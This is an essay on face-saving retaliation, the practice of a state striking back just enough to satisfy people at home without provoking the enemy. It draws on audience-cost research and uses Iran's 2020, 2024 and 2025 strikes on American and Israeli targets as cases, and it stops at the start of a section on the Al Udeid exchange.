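# Face-saving retaliation aimed at domestic and foreign audiences at once

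## What is face-saving retaliation?

In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad. Iran retaliated by firing sixteen missiles at American targets on al-Asad Air Base in Iraq, after warning the Iraqi government of the attack. No Americans died, but Iran claimed heavy American losses, and both governments then signalled that they wanted to stop.

Face-saving retaliation is a response that a government designs to look forceful at home while doing so little harm that the enemy need not answer it. "Little harm" is relative. About 100 Americans suffered concussions in Iran's strike on al-Asad, according to Michael Eisenstadt's *Iran’s Retaliation* (Washington Institute, 2025). The first attacker is the state whose strike started the exchange, here the United States. The retaliating state is the one that was struck, and its response is the counterblow.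 These labels do not indicate who began the wider quarrel, which between Washington and Tehran goes back to 1979.

Analysts have several names for the practice. DePetris (2025), in *How Trump took advantage of Iran's face-saving retaliation strategy*, used "face-saving retaliation" for Iran's response to the American airstrikes of June 2025. Tallis (2025), in *Chicken Versus Bumper Cars in Conflict Escalation*, prefers "performative aggression" and contrasts two games. In chicken, both players know they are at risk, and the one more willing to risk catastrophe wins. In bumper cars, nobody expects serious damage, so a player can ram the other with little risk, but gains little beyond a symbolic win or a way out of the quarrel.

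An attack that kills few people is not necessarily face-saving retaliation. In September 2019 Iran struck Saudi oil facilities with drones and cruise missiles, and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly approved the plan on condition that no civilians or Americans would die. The strike was still much more than a gesture, because it cut Saudi oil production by half for several weeks. Gestures can still be dangerous. The Washington Institute analysis also describes how, from mid-2020 to mid-2022, Iran's allied militias in Iraq concentrated on bombing supply convoys for American forces. Iraqi contractors ran the convoys, so the militias could claim to be fighting the Americans with almost no chance of hitting one, while Iraqis carried the risk.

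### Two tables

At home, the audience for retaliation includes the public, party rivals, hardliners and the armed forces. A leader who promises revenge and does not deliver may lose their support, which political scientists call an audience cost. Before Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, demonstrators in Tehran's Palestine Square were demanding a show of strength, and an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review treats that pressure as a cause of the strike. The demonstration shows what some Iranians wanted, but a crowd in an authoritarian capital is weak evidence of why commanders acted. Abroad, the main audience is the first attacker, followed by its allies, who may join in or urge calm, and the mediators who carry messages. Militias allied with the retaliating state also watch, and they tend to want what the hardliners want.

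The standard account of this predicament comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam. His *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game in which each leader sits at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and his own political advisers. A move that makes sense at the foreign table may be ruinous at the domestic one. Whatever the leader agrees to abroad must also survive "ratification" at home, by which Putnam meant any formal or informal process that a deal needs in order to take effect. Ratification need not be democratic. Generals or a revolutionary guard can also ratify a deal, and in 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty.

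Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a home constituency would accept. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that one government or the other rejected for domestic reasons. Putnam wrote that war was virtually inevitable once it became clear that their win-sets did not overlap at all.

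Putnam was writing about treaties and economic bargains, but his logic also applies to an exchange of missiles, where no one signs an agreement. Suppose the home audience will accept a counterblow only if it reaches a certain level of force, and the first attacker will let it pass only if the harm stays below a certain level. If force and harm were the same thing, and the home audience's minimum were above the attacker's maximum, no counterblow could satisfy both, and the leader would have to choose between humiliation and a wider war. Face-saving retaliation is an attempt to appear forceful enough for the home audience while doing little enough harm for the attacker to let it pass. Launch footage, missile counts and casualty claims raise the apparent force, while warnings, hardened targets and the attacker's own air defences limit the harm.

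Political weakness at home can even help a government bargain with its enemy. Putnam, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, argued that a negotiator gains power when the other side can see that he is unable to concede. A government that clearly has to respond can more persuasively ask its enemy, through a mediator, to tolerate some retaliation. But Schelling also warned that a leader can commit himself so firmly that the other side has no way to reach an agreement with him.

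### Face

In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), the sociologist Erving Goffman described face in everyday encounters as the good standing a person claims in company, which lasts only as long as the company goes along with the claim. Schelling applied the idea of face to states in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He described a country's face as its reputation for action, meaning what other countries expect it to do under pressure. He thought this reputation was worth fighting over because a state that backs down in one place makes others doubt its commitments elsewhere.

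In *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999), the game theorist Barry O'Neill defines losing face more exactly, as creating a common expectation that others will take you less seriously. Face is public because this expectation is common, so a humiliation known only to two governments does less damage than one everybody has watched.

O'Neill's evidence on apologies helps to explain how a staged strike could restore anyone's standing. He collected 121 incidents between 1980 and 1995 in which someone offered, demanded or refused an apology in relations between states. Many of the apologies looked insincere, and governments negotiated them and sometimes extracted them under pressure, yet they still counted. He argues that an apology between states, unlike one between friends, which conveys a feeling, is addressed mainly to the world and is meant to restore the injured state's face. If that is right, a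 counterblow might restore face in the same way, because the state has publicly hit back, whatever damage its missiles do. This is an analogy, since O'Neill's chapter concerns words and ceremonies, but disputes over ceremony can also turn deadly. In 1914 Mexico briefly detained some American sailors at Tampico. Its president was ready to apologise verbally but balked at a 21-gun salute to the American flag, and the impasse led to a battle that killed several hundred people.

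Scholars disagree about how far face is a matter of culture. Friedrichs, in *An intercultural theory of international relations* (2016), distinguishes cultures of honour, face and dignity, and argues that humiliation plays out differently in each. Nair (2019) rejects the view that face-saving is a trait of non-Western societies and, following Goffman, attributes it to the ordinary wish to avoid embarrassment. O'Neill's cases fit Nair's view better. The United States wanted the salute at Tampico, and in 1980 Jimmy Carter refused to apologise to Iran, citing America's "honor and integrity".

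### The course of an exchange

A complete exchange has seven steps, though governments skip some and run others together.

1. **First attack.** The first attacker strikes something or someone that the retaliating state cannot be seen to ignore.
2. **Public vows.** Leaders of the retaliating state promise an answer. Vows can outrun intentions. In April 2024 the Revolutionary Guards' commander, Hossein Salami, announced that any attack on Iran's people, property or interests would bring a reciprocal response. That October Israel destroyed the radars of several Iranian air-defence sites, and Iran did not strike back.
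3. **Private notice.** The retaliating state lets the enemy know what is coming, usually through a third government.
4. **Counterblow.** It fires, at a target and with weapons that it has chosen with both audiences in mind.
5. **Damage claims.** It announces what the strike destroyed or whom it killed, often with exaggeration. It may also play down what the first attack did to it, since a smaller injury calls for a smaller revenge.
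6. **Declaration of conclusion.** It states that its response is complete, often on a condition. After its attack on Israel in April 2024, as the New Statesman reported, Iran told the UN Security Council that it considered the matter concluded, and promised something tougher if Israel hit back.
7. **The first attacker's answer.** The first attacker can let the counterblow stand, reply on a small scale or escalate.

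A state can consider a matter closed without making peace. O'Neill noticed that states receiving an apology would say they considered the matter closed, but he found no case in which one said it forgave. Iran fit that pattern after its missile strike on al-Asad, when it ended the missile exchange but then began a covert campaign to kill former American officials involved in the decision to kill Soleimani, including Donald Trump.

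### Restraint, incapacity or good air defence

The definition depends on the retaliating state's intention, which is hard to judge from outside. If a retaliatory strike does little damage, the state may have deliberately held back. It may also have hit as hard as it could with poor weapons, or the defender may have shot down good ones.

Experts disagree about whether Iran meant its attack of 13 April 2024 to do damage. Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles in response to an Israeli strike that had killed Revolutionary Guards officers in Damascus. Tallis thinks Iran may have designed the attack to fail. The slow drones went first and gave hours of warning, the defences were excellent, and nobody died. Eisenstadt, at the Washington Institute, sees no reason to believe that Iran meant the attack to be symbolic. He argues that a few dozen drones would have been enough for a spectacle, and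 that Iran sent about 300 drones and missiles to get some through. The Hill op-ed *Misinterpret Iran's signals of restraint at your peril* (2024) goes further than Tallis, arguing that both the April attack and the larger missile attack of October 2024 were deliberately restrained. It disputes the view of Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, who had called the October attack "defeated and ineffective".

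The claim about October is the weakest of these. According to the op-ed, neither attack caused Israeli casualties, but Tallis records two deaths and tens of millions of dollars in damage in October, and he classes that strike as chicken. The April attack is harder to judge. Launching slow drones ahead of fast missiles does give warning, but it is also how a planner would make everything arrive at once and overwhelm the defences. And a state that fires 300 weapons and relies on its enemy to stop them has given up control over how many land. Perhaps Iran wanted some hits on military targets and was content for most of the salvo to fail, which would show some restraint but would also be a gamble.

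The explanations can also be true together. A government may hold back because it is weak. Eisenstadt, for example, attributes Iran's inaction after the Israeli strike of October 2024 to the knowledge that Israeli aircraft could now operate over Iran with impunity.

An observer needs a sign that is much more likely under restraint than under the rival explanations. Low damage is a poor sign because all three explanations predict it. Other signs are better, but none is conclusive.

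Advance notice is probably the best sign that a strike was meant to save face, because a state trying to kill people has strong reason to keep the hour secret. But Eisenstadt points out that Iran often relishes telling its enemies what is coming, to frighten them. Who gave the warning also matters. At al-Asad, American intelligence gave the troops time to take shelter, regardless of what Iran had told the Iraqi government.

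**The choice of target** can also suggest whether a strike is meant to save face. An air base is built to withstand attack and has bunkers for its people. Attacking a power station or an oil refinery, as Iran did in its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, suggests another purpose. Outsiders may influence the choice. According to the New Statesman, diplomats worked hard before the April 2024 attack to persuade Tehran to keep to military targets.

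**Timing** is more ambiguous. Iran retaliated twelve days after the Damascus strike. A delay like that gives mediators time to work and the enemy time to prepare, but it also gives the retaliating state time to ready a bigger attack.

Observers can infer something about the odds of weapons getting through that the attacker was willing to accept from their number and type. A small salvo is easier to stop than a large one, and a slow drone easier than a ballistic missile. The number can also match the attack being answered, as in June 2025, when Iran fired as many missiles at the American base at Al Udeid as the United States had dropped bombs.

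The most telling sign of face-saving retaliation can be the force a state held back, if it really could have used it. In May 2025, Pakistan did not fire its Babur cruise missile even though Indian missiles were hitting its air bases. *Pakistan's New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* (Faisal, Khan and Saadia, 2026) explains that the Babur can carry a nuclear warhead, so firing one risked sending a nuclear signal. A state's later conduct can also help show whether its earlier restraint was deliberate. *The Limits of Coercion* (Dialogue Initiatives, 2026) contrasts Iran's earlier, largely symbolic strikes with operations in 2026 that aimed to inflict material harm. Some of Iran's earlier restraint was therefore presumably deliberate, unless its weapons or skill had improved in between.

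The first attacker has the same problem and less time to solve it. Tallis observes that the attacker knows the game is bumper cars, in which collisions are expected and do little harm, but the defender may not know this.

### Both audiences hear both messages

Face-saving retaliation is difficult because each audience can also hear the message meant for the other. Putnam wrote of ordinary diplomacy that people will tolerate some difference between what a leader says at home and abroad, but "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't." A missile strike likewise has one outcome, whatever the leader tells each audience. Putnam also showed how exposure can ruin a deal. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted the arms-for-hostages deal of the 1980s, but the talks collapsed as soon as they became public.

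A state that retaliates to save face cannot hide the retaliation, because its home audience has to see it, so it can hide only the notice it gives the other side. In other cases, secrecy can help contain a conflict. Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that governments keep some military actions "backstage" because doing so shields leaders from pressure at home and shows the enemy that they want to keep the war contained. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) recommends non-public responses because they do not limit the options of the other side's leaders, and cites Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor as a case where silence helped.

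*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how a state might reassure its rivals, calls private diplomatic assurances "cheap talk" because a state gives up nothing by making them, so they prove little. Notice of a coming strike is more credible than a bare assurance if it includes the time or place, since the sender gives up surprise. But the same detail would embarrass the sender at home if it became public. Iran could present its strike on al-Asad to its own people as revenge, but Trump later announced that Iran had contacted him in advance.

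A government's boasts to its own public about its retaliation can also reach the public of the country that attacked first, whose leader has a domestic audience too. When Iran claimed to have inflicted heavy losses at al-Asad, the American government knew the claim was false because it could count its own soldiers. The American public had no such count at first, and a president whose voters believe that dozens have died is under pressure to hit back.

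Leaks do not always ruin the arrangement, because the enemy may also prefer secrecy. Carson describes how American leaders concealed clashes with Soviet pilots during the Korean War because publicity would have made the war harder to limit. The retaliating state's safety then depends partly on whether the government it has just attacked keeps quiet.

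## Do people at home punish leaders who hold back?

A government has little reason to stage a retaliatory strike unless it would lose support at home by doing nothing. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how much support leaders lose this way. Most of their evidence is about leaders who threaten another country with force and then do not use it, so not all of it applies to retaliation.

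### How a public threat can trap a leader

The theory of audience costs comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), he modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side tries to outlast the other. At every moment, each of two leaders can attack, back down or escalate while their publics watch. A leader who backs down loses whatever the quarrel was about and also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

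Suppose two governments both want a border province. At first, a government that gives up its claim loses only the province. Once its prime minister has publicly promised to fight, giving up also means facing voters who heard the promise. A prime minister who did not intend to fight would be reluctant to take that risk. The other government can therefore treat the promise as evidence that he means it, unlike a private message that carries no such risk.

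The promise can also trap him. If he moves troops to the border and repeats the promise every week, the political damage from backing down may come to exceed the damage from war. He will then prefer to fight, even though he would have traded the province away at the start. If the other government sees this in time and has not trapped itself too, it will give way. If both are trapped before either learns that the other won't back down, they will go to war over a province that neither originally thought worth a war.

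In Fearon's model, the publicly known military balance has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both governments took it into account before entering. The outcome depends instead on which leader would be punished more at home for retreating. Fearon expected that to be the leader of a democracy, and concluded that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

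Fearon assumed audience costs rather than explaining where they come from, as Slantchev (2012) notes in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*. Fearon justified the assumption by saying that a leader's opponents at home "deplore the international loss of credibility, face, or honor" and would punish the leader for it. He also assumed that these costs are higher in democracies, which he called a "plausible working hypothesis".

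A vow of revenge works much like the prime minister's promise. It may make the first attacker hesitate to strike again, but it also increases the punishment a leader faces at home for doing nothing. Face-saving retaliation is meant to look like an attack to people at home and like restraint to those abroad, a move that Fearon's model doesn't include.

### What survey experiments found

Audience costs are hard to find in the historical record, even if they are large. Leaders who expect voters to punish a bluff will avoid bluffing, so historians will find few cases of such punishment.

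In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) avoided this problem by putting experiments in opinion surveys. He told respondents that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour, and he randomly varied the invader's type of government, its motive, its power and the American interests at stake. Some respondents then read that the president had said the United States would stay out, while others read that he had threatened to intervene but had not followed through. The invasion went unopposed in both cases, so any difference between the groups in approval of the president had to come from the empty threat.

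Tomz found that the president who bluffed did worse across a wide range of conditions, especially if he had escalated further before giving up, for instance by displaying force as well as threatening it. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61% excluding those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation. Most were worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself.

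A leader has to weigh the approval he would lose by backing down against the approval he would lose by going to war. Tomz did not make this comparison, but Trager and Vavreck (2011) did in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. In two large experiments on representative samples, they measured approval of the president at every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. They found that a president can lose more approval by backing down than by fighting a war he will not win. If that is right, a leader who cares only about his approval could be politically safer striking back hard than not striking back at all. But respondents spent only a few minutes imagining a failed war, so the experiments probably understate how unpopular a real one would become.

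Party loyalty does not seem to protect a leader much. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect*, ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition and found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for making a threat and backing down. He had not yet taken office, so his supporters might treat him differently once he had been in power for years.

### Inconsistency, belligerence and weakness

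People may disapprove of a president who bluffs for several reasons, and which reason they have matters for retaliation. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue that the usual experiment is "double-barreled" because it compares a president who threatens and retreats with one who never threatens. Some respondents may disapprove of the first president because he broke his word. Others may disapprove because he threatened war at all, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. An experiment that combines the two overestimates how much people care about consistency.

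*Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "audience cost", which depend on what backing down is compared with. In Tomz's surveys, a leader who backs down does worse than one who stayed out, while in Fearon's model he does worse than if he had carried on. A government that has just been attacked is closer to Fearon's version because it never had the option of staying out.

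Researchers can isolate the effect of inconsistency by testing whether people also punish a leader who promises peace and then fights. Abraham Lincoln did this in 1861, when he said he would not invade the South and then ordered an attack at Manassas. In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) divided 2,226 respondents into six groups and gave them Tomz's story of an invasion. For some groups, the president threatened to send troops and then did not ("backing out"). For others, he promised to stay out and then sent troops ("backing in"). The president lost support in both cases, but he lost more by backing out. They concluded that people value consistency whether a leader backs out or backs in.

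A later team repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and replicated only half of that result. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) reports that respondents still punished a president who backed out, but supported one who backed in just as much as one who kept his word. People may care less about consistency than Levy and colleagues thought, or care about it only at some times and in some circumstances. Either way, the evidence that people punish leaders for failing to use promised force has held up better than the evidence that they punish leaders for breaking a promise of peace.

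That asymmetry creates a problem for a retaliating state that wants to end an exchange. When the state declares its retaliation over, it is in effect promising not to fight. If people at home do not punish a leader for breaking such a promise, the enemy cannot rely on their anger to make him keep it.

A third reason for disapproval is that the leader looks weak. People may be angry that their country was attacked and did nothing, even if the leader had made no threat or promise. In the surveys by Tomz and by Levy and colleagues, one foreign country invades another and the United States decides whether to help, but American forces are not attacked. The surveys therefore measure fairly well how much people disapprove of a broken threat, but much less well how much they disapprove when a leader ignores an attack on their own country. That disapproval is presumably stronger.

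### Do audience costs appear in real crises?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders avoid threats that would commit them to fight. They prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which leaves them free to decide later what the consequences are. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have.
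- People care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.
- People care about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end of a democracy's threats do not think about its domestic politics in the way that the theory requires.

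The third point weakens Fearon's theory but strengthens the case for face-saving retaliation. If people care about honour whether or not their leader has made a threat, a leader cannot escape their anger by keeping quiet after an attack. Snyder and Borghard quote Thomas Schelling's remark about the game of chicken that "it takes two not to play", meaning that a country loses if it declines a public challenge. They also found that audience costs mattered somewhat in a few cases where the public was hawkish before the leader said anything. A public whose country has just been attacked is likely to be hawkish too.

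Snyder and Borghard's account of how leaders back out of threats comes close to describing staged retaliation. A leader can say that the enemy's action was not the type he warned about, that he will respond later or by other means, or that he has already carried out the threat through some minor action, such as boycotting the enemy's Olympics. This works best if the enemy cooperates, but they add that an enemy who foresees the escape has less reason to fear the threat. A state that repeatedly answers attacks with harmless strikes may find that its vows of revenge stop deterring others, even if they still satisfy its own people.

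The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) made a similar case against the theory after examining great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders do not create audience costs on purpose, that their opponents ignore these costs, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. He considered the claim about opponents the most important, because domestic politics can strengthen a threat only if the other side understands those politics.

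Slantchev finds the evidence for that claim thin. During the Eastern Crisis of 1878, a Russian ambassador advised his government not to let warlike British opinion provoke it, and Trachtenberg takes this as a sign that British opinion did not matter to Russia. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that missiles in Cuba would create serious domestic trouble for the American president, but Trachtenberg sets this aside because Khrushchev was not very interested. Slantchev also observes that leaders who avoid public commitments must expect to suffer for breaking them, so he thinks Trachtenberg's evidence that leaders avoid such commitments supports the theory's basic assumption.

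Slantchev's best example is the border dispute that led to war between India and China in 1962. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, negotiated with China in secret for years, until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The outcry was so strong that his government refused the concessions China wanted and moved its troops forward. China concluded that Nehru could no longer compromise, and attacked. Trachtenberg chose crises that ended peacefully, which excludes cases like this, where pressure at home kept a leader from backing down, as Fearon described. Snyder and Borghard also studied this war, but they do not think that audience costs often play a significant part in crises.

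Both sides accept that leaders fear public opinion and try to keep their options open. Secrecy is one way to do that. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that American presidents often keep a crisis out of the public eye when the stakes are modest and they are not confident of winning, because public attention makes a bad outcome more politically damaging. A government can keep a crisis private after an attack only if the attack itself is secret or easy to deny. Once foreign missiles have hit its capital on live television, it has to limit the political damage some other way.

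### Can a smaller action stand in for the one a leader promised?

Most audience-cost experiments compare a leader who carries out a threat with one who does nothing. Real leaders often do something in between, which Lin-Greenberg (2019) calls policy substitution in *Backing up, not backing down*. He argues that a president who threatens war but imposes sanctions instead, for example, can face a smaller audience cost than if he had done nothing.

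Lin-Greenberg's finding that a president can satisfy people at home with sanctions is the closest experimental support for face-saving retaliation. But sanctions are openly a smaller measure than war, so voters who approve of them know what they are approving. Approval of a staged strike may depend on people at home believing that it did more harm than it did. If they knew the truth, they might still be satisfied, as they can be with sanctions, or they might feel cheated.

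The reason a leader gives for holding back also matters. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that a president who backs down loses less support if he says that new information changed his mind. Levy and colleagues found that the same explanation helped a president who threatened to use force and then stayed out more than one who promised to stay out and then intervened. Respondents who heard it rewarded the president who stayed out. After an attack, a government could similarly say that the enemy's strike had done less damage than it first appeared, but this would work only if no photographs of the damage emerged to contradict it.

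Leaders can also present restraint as victory. Quek and Koo's *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024) tested this in China during the trade war with the United States. Certain "win frames", which describe a retreat as a success, made Chinese respondents more likely to think China had won and reduced the political damage to their government from backing down. But the American government could spoil this effect in China by using the same frames about itself, even if America was the side backing down. Two governments that both claim victory may therefore undermine each other's claims.

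A leader who repairs his standing at home does not necessarily repair it abroad. In *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, Quek, Kohama and Tago (2024) ran experiments in Japan about its real dispute with China. The explanations that reduced a leader's losses at home also persuaded his own public that the country's reputation had suffered less, but they generally did nothing for its reputation among foreigners. When a state retaliates, a good explanation may calm the public at home, but the first attacker may still conclude that it can strike again without suffering much in return.

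### Home audiences in autocracies

Several of the states that have used face-saving retaliation are not democracies. Fearon expected such states to have lower audience costs, but later research has cast doubt on this. An autocrat may not have to win elections, but generals, party rivals or a revolutionary guard can remove him if they act together. He also has more to lose than a democratic leader, because falling from power may mean prison or death. Slantchev points out that this harsher penalty can offset the lower chance of suffering it, so autocrats and democratic leaders may face similar risks overall.

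In the Eastern Crisis of 1878, strong nationalist and pan-Slav feeling led Russia's autocratic government to refuse concessions until it had no allies left and was close to war with Britain. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling with threats over Morocco, and his government then suffered serious political damage at home for what looked like a humiliating retreat.

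In other work, Slantchev argued that dictatorships and democracies both have trouble producing audience costs. Opponents of a dictator are too frightened to point out his failures, and opponents of an elected leader will criticise him whatever he does, so voters learn little from their complaints. He thinks that a free and unbiased press may matter more than the form of government. This suggests that an autocrat who stages a strike has an advantage, because his newspapers will not investigate whether it hit anything, though he is less able to stop his citizens from hearing what the enemy's government says about it.

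*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that it didn't carry out. A government that wants to sound tough and do little is therefore safer saying "they will regret this" than naming a target, a date or a weapon.

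Vague threats may carry little political risk at home and still do harm abroad. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey of foreign-policy experts in the United States, Britain, Australia and six Indo-Pacific countries, who considered a hypothetical crisis with China. When China handled the crisis privately, American experts were the most confident that it would back down. When Chinese public opinion was added to the scenario, the American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve, as Fearon would predict. But Chinese publicity also pushed the experts towards approving a military response more often than towards caution, so those who were convinced by China's tough talk did not necessarily want to give way.

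The Chinese public is not simply an obstacle to compromise. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down*, presented Chinese respondents in 2015 with a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested five ways in which their leaders might explain a concession. Four of them raised approval above what a leader got for simply conceding:

- promising economic sanctions in place of force
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation
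- pointing to the cost of conflict for China's development
- accepting mediation by the United Nations

The exception was backing down in the face of American military threats, which lowered approval below the level for an unexplained concession, especially among nationalists and hawks. This suggests that a first attacker who publicly warns its victim not to respond may make restraint harder, because a leader who then holds back appears to be obeying an enemy. The promise of sanctions is another case of a lesser action replacing a greater one, and it worked in an autocracy.

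The people who most want revenge may also be the hardest to calm. In *Managing Nationalism*, Quek and Chan (2024) tested arguments that the Chinese government uses to contain hostility to foreigners. The arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings about the rival did not change. The arguments worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless they were clearly aware that the government was trying to persuade them.

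All of these Chinese surveys may understate how much people disapprove of backing down, because people in an authoritarian state may not tell a pollster that they disapprove of their leaders. A government that depends more on its officers than on its citizens may also care little about public opinion. Surveys of the general public do not measure how a revolutionary guard would react to an unanswered attack.

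### A worked example

A symbolic strike can be attractive when doing nothing would hurt a leader politically, as an invented example shows. A foreign air force has bombed a country's military base, and the country's president has three options. Each option's score is the political damage it would do to the president, plus the chance of escalation to war multiplied by the harm of war, which is set at 20. Lower scores are better.

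| Option | Political cost | Chance of escalation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Symbolic strike | 3 | 0.1 | 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5 |
| Heavy strike | 0 | 0.6 | 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 |

The symbolic strike is clearly the best choice. It hurts the president politically, because some hardliners will think it feeble, but far less than doing nothing would. He would prefer it even if he were not especially frightened of war. With the other numbers unchanged, it remains the best option for any value of the harm from war between 6 and 70. Below 6 he would choose the heavy strike, and above 70 he would do nothing.

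The plan can fail in two ways. If the public learns that the president staged the strike, the political damage rises from 3 to 9 and the total becomes 9 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. If the enemy misreads the strike as a serious attack, the chance of escalation rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the total becomes 3 + 0.4 × 20 = 11. Either failure alone is slightly worse for the president than doing nothing. If both happen, the total is 17, worse than the heavy strike.

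Misreading is a realistic danger because hostile publics are hard to reassure. Quek and Bell (2025), in *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, ran parallel surveys in China and the United States in 2020 and 2023. Reminding respondents of facts that ought to make the other country seem less threatening, such as economic ties and the existence of nuclear weapons, did not easily soften their perceptions of threat. Governments have better information than survey respondents, though less time.

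The president must choose before he knows whether either failure will occur. Each failure adds 6 to his score, so the symbolic strike is better on average than doing nothing as long as the chances of exposure and misreading add up to less than about 83%. So he can be right to try it even if he would regret it if it failed. With these numbers, a private warning to the enemy that cuts the chance of misreading by 40 percentage points is worth sending only if it raises the chance of exposure by less than 40 points.

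The example favors inaction because it assumes that doing nothing carries no risk of war, but an attacker that meets no resistance may strike again. The example also treats the exchange as a single event. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) models recurring disputes, and in its model a country will accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting peace to last. A president who expects another attack next month has less reason to lose popularity by holding back now.

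The result also depends on what the president said before he chose. Suppose that 4 points of the 10-point penalty for doing nothing come from his public vow of revenge, and the other 6 from anger at the attack itself. Without the vow, the penalty for doing nothing would have been 6 points, only one more than for a symbolic strike that went perfectly. Doing nothing would then have been the better choice if the combined chance of failure was above about 17%.

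## How did Iran answer the US bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025?

In June 2025 Iran's leaders faced a choice much like the president's in the invented example. Israel had been bombing Iran since it started the war on 13 June. The United States struck first in its own exchange with Iran, bombing three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran was already firing missiles at Israel, but it answered the United States with a single small barrage at a nearly empty air base in Qatar, after giving warning. Trump announced a ceasefire within hours.

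### From the bombing to the ceasefire

On Saturday 21 June, Qatar's prime minister met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Istanbul to try to restart nuclear talks between Iran and the United States. The Qataris thought they were making good progress, CNN (2025) reported. Early the next morning, Iranian time, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs, 12 on the enrichment plant at Fordow and two on the plant at Natanz, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June*. American cruise missiles hit a third site, at Isfahan. Iran vowed that the United States would "directly pay" (CNN, 2025).

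The American military had been preparing for Iranian retaliation for days. Al Udeid Air Base, outside Doha, is the largest American base in the Middle East and normally houses about 10,000 people. Satellite images showed that about 40 aircraft had left by 20 June (Sharifi, 2025, *Iran's Attack On US Air Base In Qatar Highly Symbolic*). An official told Middle East Eye that on Sunday 22 June, after the bombing, American and Iranian officials used Qatar as a go-between to coordinate the coming attack.

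General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told reporters that the United States "began to receive indications and warnings" of an attack on Monday morning (Altman, 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*). Trump ordered bases in the region to keep as few people in place as possible, which left about 44 American soldiers at Al Udeid with two batteries of Patriot air-defence missiles. A regional source told Reuters that Iran had informed Washington through two diplomatic channels hours ahead, and had also told Doha. According to The Jerusalem Post, even Israel learned when the attack would come and what Iran would probably target. The American embassy told its citizens in Qatar to take shelter, and Qatar closed its airspace.

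Iran fired the missiles at about 7.30 p.m. Qatar time, 12.30 p.m. in Washington. That night, a Qatari general said air defences had shot down seven missiles before they reached Qatari territory and then 11 of another 12, Janes reported. One landed inside the base, but nobody was killed or injured.

Qatar's prime minister was at home, discussing with officials how to calm the war between Iran and Israel, when the defence ministry phoned to say missiles were coming. Salem reports what happened next in *How Qatar defused Iran's attack on the largest US-run base*, based on the account of the foreign ministry's spokesman, Majed Al-Ansari. Trump rang the emir, told him Israel was willing to accept a ceasefire, and asked him to get Iran's agreement. The prime minister spoke to the American vice president, JD Vance, while Qatar's chief negotiator spoke to the Iranians. Just after 1 a.m. in Doha,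 some five and a half hours after the launch, Trump announced a "Complete and Total CEASEFIRE" between Israel and Iran.

Araghchi replied to Trump's ceasefire announcement that there was no agreement yet, but that Iran would stop if Israel stopped by 4 a.m. Tehran time. Both sides kept firing into the morning. When Israel sent jets to retaliate for what it called Iranian violations, Trump pressed its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to call them back, and Israel bombed only a radar site near Tehran. The ceasefire took effect on 24 June and lasted until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

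### Fourteen missiles for fourteen bombs

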